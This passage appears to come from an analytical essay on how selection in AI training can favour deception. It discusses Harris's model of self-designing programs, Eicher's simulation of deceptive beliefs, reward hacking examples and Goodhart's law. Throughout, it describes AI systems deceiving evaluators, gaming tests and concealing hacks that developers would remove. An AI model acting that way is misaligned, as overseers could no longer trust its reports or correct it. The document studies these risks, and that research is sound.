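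### Separating capability from cheating

The most informative experiment would be a longer version of Jose and Stastny's comparison. Researchers could train copies of one model on the same realistic tasks, leaving loopholes open for some copies and closing them for the others, and give none of them safety training. They would measure honesty and restraint at regular intervals, in situations both like and unlike the training tasks. If both groups became equally capable but only the copies with loopholes became dishonest, better scoring would solve much of the problem. If both became dishonest, selection for capability would itself be a cause.

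The measurements should separate dishonesty from ignorance. A model that wrongly reports that a program works may have missed a fault, or it may have seen the test fail and reported a pass. Researchers could check the record of what the model had seen before it made the claim, and count a false report as dishonest only if that record included evidence against it. Without this check, a more knowledgeable model would look more honest because it made fewer mistakes.

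El and Zou's experiment needs a test of whether the falsehoods increased sales. Researchers could correct the false claims in the trained models' pitches, keep the style, and show customers both versions. If the corrected pitches sold just as well, a developer could remove the falsehoods without losing sales. If they sold worse, the difference would show how strongly customers were selecting for deception. Researchers could also let customers receive the product before their next purchase, to see whether that pressure lasts once they find out what they bought.

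Developers could also repeat Ren and colleagues' analysis using successive models from the same company. They would need to measure honesty directly, such as by how often a model cheats when it has the chance, instead of measuring how much people like its answers. To separate the effect of capability from that of safety training, they would have to publish each model's results from before and after safety training.

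## What is selected when evaluators can be deceived

Developers might try to get honest AI systems by refusing to copy dishonest ones. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this kind of control with two types of AI, aligned and self-directed. In this model, selection favours the aligned type whenever $\pi>c$, where $\pi$ is the penalty people impose on self-directed systems and $c$ is the disadvantage of being aligned.

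The penalty works only if people detect self-directed systems often enough. Suppose a system loses half a copy when it is recognised as self-directed, while being aligned reduces a system's copies by a tenth of a copy. If people recognise only one self-directed system in ten, the expected penalty is 0.05 of a copy. That is less than the 0.1 lost through alignment, so self-directed systems have the advantage. Boudry and Friederich's domestication argument therefore depends on how well the people doing the selecting can tell aligned systems from self-directed ones.

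### A branching tree of programs

Harris developed a mathematical theory of selection among AI systems that design their own successors. In this theory, people control a program's fitness, the amount of computing resources they give its successors. They can't control which successors it designs, but they can decide whether to run them. They might decide by measuring how well a program does its other work, or by judging it themselves, for instance after talking to it.

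Harris arranges the possible programs as an endlessly branching tree. Mutations in DNA are small and roughly reversible, but an AI could design a successor almost entirely unlike itself, and its line would almost never return to an earlier design. The tree has plenty of room to grow because the number of programs that fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits.

The biologist Ronald Fisher proved in 1930 that selection raises average fitness from one generation to the next if offspring are exact copies of their parents. The increase in each generation equals the variance of fitness divided by its average. If half the programs leave 1.2 copies each and half leave 0.8, the variance is 0.04 and the average is 1, so the next generation's average is 1.04. This result is a special case of the Price equation in which the trait is fitness itself.

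Fisher's result fails when offspring differ enough from their parents. Harris gives a biological example, called survival of the flattest, in which fitness depends on two traits and declines with distance from a peak. A peak of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation supports a long-run growth factor of about 0.76, because most offspring fall off it. A peak half as high but ten times as wide supports about 0.90, so the population on the lower peak outcompetes the one on the higher peak. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect.

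Self-designing AI could do even worse. Suppose every program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is half as fit as its parent. People would have no better design to choose, so fitness would fall towards zero however carefully they selected. A capable AI would presumably try to avoid this, but it could make mistakes. A temporary fall in fitness might also be a necessary step towards a better design, as it was in some of the Avida runs.

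### Lineage exponents

Because a program's own fitness is a poor guide to its long-term success, Harris defines a lineage exponent that takes its descendants into account. If $Z_n(s)$ is the total size of program $n$'s line after $s$ generations, starting from one copy, the lineage exponent is

$$g_n=\lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

when this limit exists. It is the line's average growth factor per generation, using the geometric mean, which multiplies the factors together and takes a root. Suppose one line's average fitness alternates between 1 and 4, while another's is always 2.2. The first has the higher ordinary average, 2.5, but its lineage exponent is only 2. After ten generations, it has grown 1,024-fold and the steady line about 2,656-fold.

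A line with a higher exponent eventually crowds out one with a lower exponent. In one of Harris's examples, the original program has a fitness of 1, and each program is equally likely to design a better or a worse successor. The first step changes fitness by 0.5, the second by 0.25, and so on. A program produced by one step up and then one step down has a fitness of 1.25, which is better than the original, but its descendants can never exceed 1.5. Lines that improve at every step approach 2, so the 1.25 program's descendants shrink toward zero as a share of the population.

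No program can have a higher exponent than its parent, because its descendants are also its parent's descendants. A design decision can therefore preserve a line's prospects or permanently limit them, but it cannot improve them.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by their descendants' results for a similar reason. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), an agent's own benchmark score can be a misleading sign of its potential to improve itself. But a lineage exponent depends on an infinite future, and engineers can observe only the descendants produced so far.

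### Locked copies

Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value, $f^*$, if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed probability, $\eta$, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies, so a later bad design can't lower the fitness of its descendants.

Suppose $f^*$ is 2 and $\eta$ is 0.1. Once a program with a fitness of 1.95 appears, its locked copies multiply by 1.95 in every generation. Harris divides the population into locked programs with fitness above some threshold, say 1.9, and everything else. An unlocked program may have a fitness above 1.9, but at least a tenth of its offspring become locked copies and join the high-fitness group, leaving at most 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 outside it. Locked programs at or below the threshold multiply by at most 1.9. The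 high-fitness group therefore outgrows the rest, and the same argument works for thresholds closer and closer to 2.

The proof sets no limit on how long selection takes. If the high-fitness group started as one program in a thousand and multiplied by 1.95 each generation while the rest multiplied by 1.9, it would need about 270 generations to reach half the population.

A weaker condition is that every program has at least probability $\eta$ of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. This keeps the long-run geometric mean of average fitness at or above $\eta f^*$, which is only 0.2 in the example. Average fitness can still keep oscillating. Even locking isn't enough if fitness has no upper limit, because a new program may be so fit that its offspring far outnumber the earlier locked copies, and most of those offspring may be useless.

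High fitness also doesn't guarantee safety. Harris shows that the expected benefit to people approaches the benefit expected from programs with fitness $f^*$, provided that the expected benefit varies smoothly with fitness and its downside is limited. But a high expected benefit offers little protection if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe. If one program in a million is catastrophic and people run a million independently designed programs, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is catastrophic.

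### Usefulness plus deception

Harris then supposes that a program can gain fitness both by being useful and by deceiving its evaluators. The two contributions add up, so

$$f=f_C+f_D$$

where $f_C$ comes from real capability and $f_D$ from deception. Suppose an ordinary program has a fitness of 1, usefulness adds 0.5 and deception adds 0.3. Four kinds of program start out equally common, and all of them copy themselves faithfully.

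| Program | Fitness | Share at the start | Share after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither useful nor deceptive | 1.0 | 25% | 0.2% |
| Deceptive only | 1.3 | 25% | 3.2% |
| Useful only | 1.5 | 25% | 13.4% |
| Useful and deceptive | 1.8 | 25% | 83.1% |

After ten generations, about 97% of the programs are useful and 86% are deceptive. Evaluators would correctly see that the population was becoming much more useful, and might conclude that their selection was working.

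A smaller reward for deception would slow its spread without preventing it. If deception added only 0.01 to fitness, useful deceivers would still outnumber useful honest programs by ten to one after about 350 generations. More generally, Harris proves that if the locking condition holds and fitness has an upper limit, the average contributions from usefulness and deception both approach their highest reachable values.

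The proof assumes that a program can have any combination of usefulness and deception, and that deceptive programs are neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. Both assumptions could be wrong. If a program had to divide a fixed amount of computation between working and deceiving, selection would favour whichever added more fitness per unit of computation. That would be honest work if deception were difficult, but it could be deception if evaluators were easy to fool.

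Catching most deceivers may not help much either. Suppose there are 100 equally common ways to deceive. Evaluators detect 99 of them and reduce a program's fitness by 0.5 for using any of these, while the other one works and adds 0.1. Deception then lowers fitness by 0.49 on average, but selection acts on each kind separately, so it eliminates the 99 that fail and spreads the one that works. To stop deception from spreading, evaluators have to ensure that even the most successful kind doesn't raise fitness.

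### Objective criteria

Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. If no person's opinion affects a program's fitness, the program gains nothing by deceiving people. Harris accepts that it could still gain by reward hacking, and claims only that objective criteria would remove the selection pressure for deceiving human evaluators.

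Reward hacking can bring back the pressure to deceive even when the test is objective. GenProg's empty list, for example, passed such a test, and the researchers noticed because the trick was obvious. Such hacks spread openly if developers leave them in. But if developers remove the ones they notice, their judgement becomes part of the fitness function again, and programs that conceal their hacks have an advantage.

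Many of the qualities that people want also have no objective test. A computer can easily check whether a program sorts a list, but it is harder for it to check whether medical advice was frank or whether a summary left out something embarrassing. If developers selected only on what a computer can check, these other qualities would depend on chance and on how they correlate with the measured traits, as hens' temperament did when egg producers didn't select for it.

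The theory also leaves out a lot that could matter. Harris's programs don't communicate, form coalitions or adapt their designs to what people and other programs are doing. A program therefore can't respond to stricter evaluators by designing a more careful deceiver. The tree also rules out merging two programs or reusing parts of an abandoned one, though both are routine in software development. The theory is a toy model in a preprint, and Harris describes its conclusions as provisional.

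### Beliefs that look good on a test

In Harris's theorem, evaluators cannot learn. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) includes evaluators that improve, but it offers a simulation rather than a proof. It is also a preprint about a toy model and uses no real language models.

Each simulated AI model holds a set of "beliefs". Each belief is a pair of numbers, an alignment signal (how good the belief looks on a test) and a true value (how much good it does in the world). A model's score is roughly the average signal of the beliefs that the test questions activate. Models with higher scores leave more copies, and true value has no direct effect on copying.

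A belief counts as deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative. This definition is much broader than lying, because it includes sincere but harmful mistakes that evaluators approve of.

In the simplest version, signal and value each follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a correlation of $\rho$. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

$$\frac14-\frac{\arcsin(\rho)}{2\pi}$$

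If $\rho$ is 0, the signal gives no information about value, so the four combinations of positive or negative signal and value are equally common, and 25% of beliefs are deceptive. The share falls to 16.7% if $\rho$ is 0.5 and to 10.2% if $\rho$ is 0.8, which would be a high correlation for most tests. It reaches zero only when $\rho$ is 1.

Selection removes beliefs with negative signals, which makes deceptive beliefs more common. Their share rose from 25% to an average of 34.7% by the end of the simulation when $\rho$ was 0, but stayed at zero when $\rho$ was 1. Models also did more good on average as $\rho$ increased, with final true value rising from about zero to 0.40.

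The share of deceptive beliefs can rise without models becoming worse. An earlier online version, *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, gives a default $\rho$ of 0.5, for which the starting share is 16.7%. In Eicher's runs with different strengths of selection, the final share was between 19.0% and 21.4%, but average true value also rose, from about zero to roughly 0.2. Selection favoured all beliefs with a good signal, and at this correlation, more of them were beneficial than harmful.

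### Why stronger selection changed little

Eicher controls the strength of selection with a number, $\beta$. If one model scores 0.2 higher than another, it is 2.7 times as likely to be copied when $\beta$ is 5, and 20 times as likely when $\beta$ is 15. Yet changing $\beta$ from 1 to 15 barely affected the final share of deceptive beliefs.

This is probably because these runs had no mutation. Selection could only choose among the models that existed at the start, and stronger selection made the winners take over sooner. The earlier version used 300 models with 50 beliefs each. The average of 50 random signals has a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the best of 300 such averages should be about 0.41. Eicher reports final scores between 0.39 and 0.43, so a hundred generations of evolution did about as well as picking the best of 300 random models.

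Later runs added mutation, so each belief had a small chance of being replaced by a random one. This gave selection more variation to act on. At the strongest selection, the average score reached 0.96, compared with 0.70 without mutation. True value didn't improve with the score, and it was slightly lower under strong selection (−0.083) than under weak selection (−0.058).

This result follows largely from how Eicher set up the beliefs, which in these runs came from three clusters. Benign beliefs had an average signal of 0.7 and an average value of 0.7. Deceptive beliefs had the same average signal but an average value of −0.7, and neutral beliefs were low on both. The test therefore could not distinguish benign beliefs from deceptive ones, and could only favour both over neutral ones. The earlier version's settings had four deceptive beliefs for every three benign ones, so replacing every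 neutral belief with a mixture in that proportion would give an average value of −0.1. Selection moved the models towards that figure.

### The rise from 10% to 32%

Eicher reports that when the deceptive cluster made up only 10% of the starting beliefs, 31.8% of beliefs were deceptive at the end, and calls this troubling. But the two percentages measure different things, because the first includes only beliefs from the deceptive cluster, while the second includes every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, whichever cluster it came from.

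Many neutral beliefs meet that definition from the start, because their values vary widely around an average close to zero. With the spreads given in *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, about 31% of neutral beliefs and 8% of benign ones count as deceptive. The starting share of deceptive beliefs was therefore between 27% and 30%, depending on how the program adjusts the other two clusters. On a like-for-like comparison, selection made them only slightly more common.

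### Which measures reduced deception

Eicher also tested several changes to how evaluators work. In one, evaluators regularly added questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs. In another, they became better at telling good beliefs from bad, which the simulation represents by raising the correlation between signal and value. A final scenario combined both changes with mutation. The table gives the differences from a baseline with none of these.

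| Change | Test score | True value | Deceptive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions | No significant change | −0.060 | Not given |
| Better evaluators | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) | −4.4 points |
| Both, with mutation | No significant change | +0.122 | −8.7 points |

A score can fall just because a test has become harder to fool. In these runs, models scored lower with better evaluators but probably did slightly more good, which is what a better test should achieve. Eicher still considers the lower score a serious drawback, because models that score badly attract fewer users.

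Only the combined scenario reduced deception without lowering scores. Eicher attributes this to the three measures reinforcing one another: mutation supplies new beliefs, the new questions put pressure on deceptive ones, and better evaluators direct selection towards true value. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it because Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs. Mutation and better evaluators might have achieved the same result without the new questions. In the earlier version's settings, the combined scenario also had more frequent updates and a higher target for the evaluators' accuracy (0.95 instead of 0.90).

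The improvement was also limited. Under those settings, about 42% of beliefs were deceptive at the start, so a reduction of 8.7 percentage points would leave many. The simulation also assumes that evaluators improve but includes no account of how they would do so, which is the hard part in practice.

### Goodhart's law

Both models are versions of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A proxy that reliably indicates quality among ordinary candidates may be a bad guide to it among candidates that selection has pushed to extremes.

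*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A language model can write three answers to a question. The reward is 60% acceptability, which is what people want, and 40% a feature unrelated to acceptability.

| Answer | Probability | Acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

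The correlation between reward and acceptability is about 0.88 because the hack is rare, but the hack earns the highest reward. Answers picked at random have an average acceptability of 0.74. If a developer generates four answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, the average rises to 0.84. With 100 answers, the average falls to 0.47 because the hack is usually among them.

Under the same reward, moderate selection therefore helped but strong selection did harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result, which it calls Goldilocks' law. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect proxy can cause a catastrophe, but maximising a suitable proxy can still improve on current performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

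The harm from strong selection depends partly on how often the proxy makes very large errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results in which selection remains useful if extremely good outcomes are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further selection first becomes useless and then harmful. Eicher's simplest version uses normal distributions, so a higher signal always means a higher expected value as long as $\rho$ is positive. It therefore can't produce the reversal in the example of the three answers, and may make strong selection look safer than it is.

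Goodhart's law has exceptions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that some proxies never become harmful, and that stronger optimisation doesn't always make results worse. The outcome depends on the measure and on what the candidates can do to influence it.

### Which assumptions hold in training

The most important assumption, that selection acts on a proxy, clearly holds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that developers build rewards from people's ratings, other models' ratings or automatic checks. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that Harris's assumption that deception can raise fitness also holds at least some of the time.

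A constant $\rho$ is much less realistic. High rewards tend to go with good answers early in training, but strong optimisation pushes a model towards unusual answers that the evaluator has rarely seen and rates less reliably. *Better Call Reward* (2026), on models for legal reasoning, proposes tracking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward during training. A correlation near 1 is healthy, and a drift towards zero or below is a warning. Developers can do this only if they can measure the true reward independently for at least a sample of answers.

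Evaluators can also improve, as Eicher's do. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewing agent evolves together with the coding agent whose work it reviews. Whether this keeps $\rho$ high depends on what the reviewer has to do to succeed. A reviewer that evolved to predict the results of a flawed test could learn to approve hacks that pass that test.

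Harris's locking condition holds only loosely. Developers keep old models, and the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of earlier agents, so a bad redesign needn't destroy a good design. But a stored model doesn't keep multiplying as a locked copy does, and companies retire models that still work well. Without locking, Harris's proof doesn't guarantee that either deception or usefulness will reach its maximum, but this is no reason to expect honesty.

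Eicher's runs without mutation resemble a company's choice among a few finished models. With so few options, a fairly good test may be enough. Reinforcement learning is closer to the runs with mutation, since it keeps producing new behaviour. Evaluators good enough to choose between finished models may therefore not be good enough to provide the reward in training.

Developers who want to know whether their evaluators are good enough should examine the candidates that selection favours. In the example of the three answers, a random sample of 50 would contain about one hack, and the correlation would look excellent. If the developers instead checked the winners from many batches of 100 with a slower, more reliable method, they would find that about 87% were hacks.
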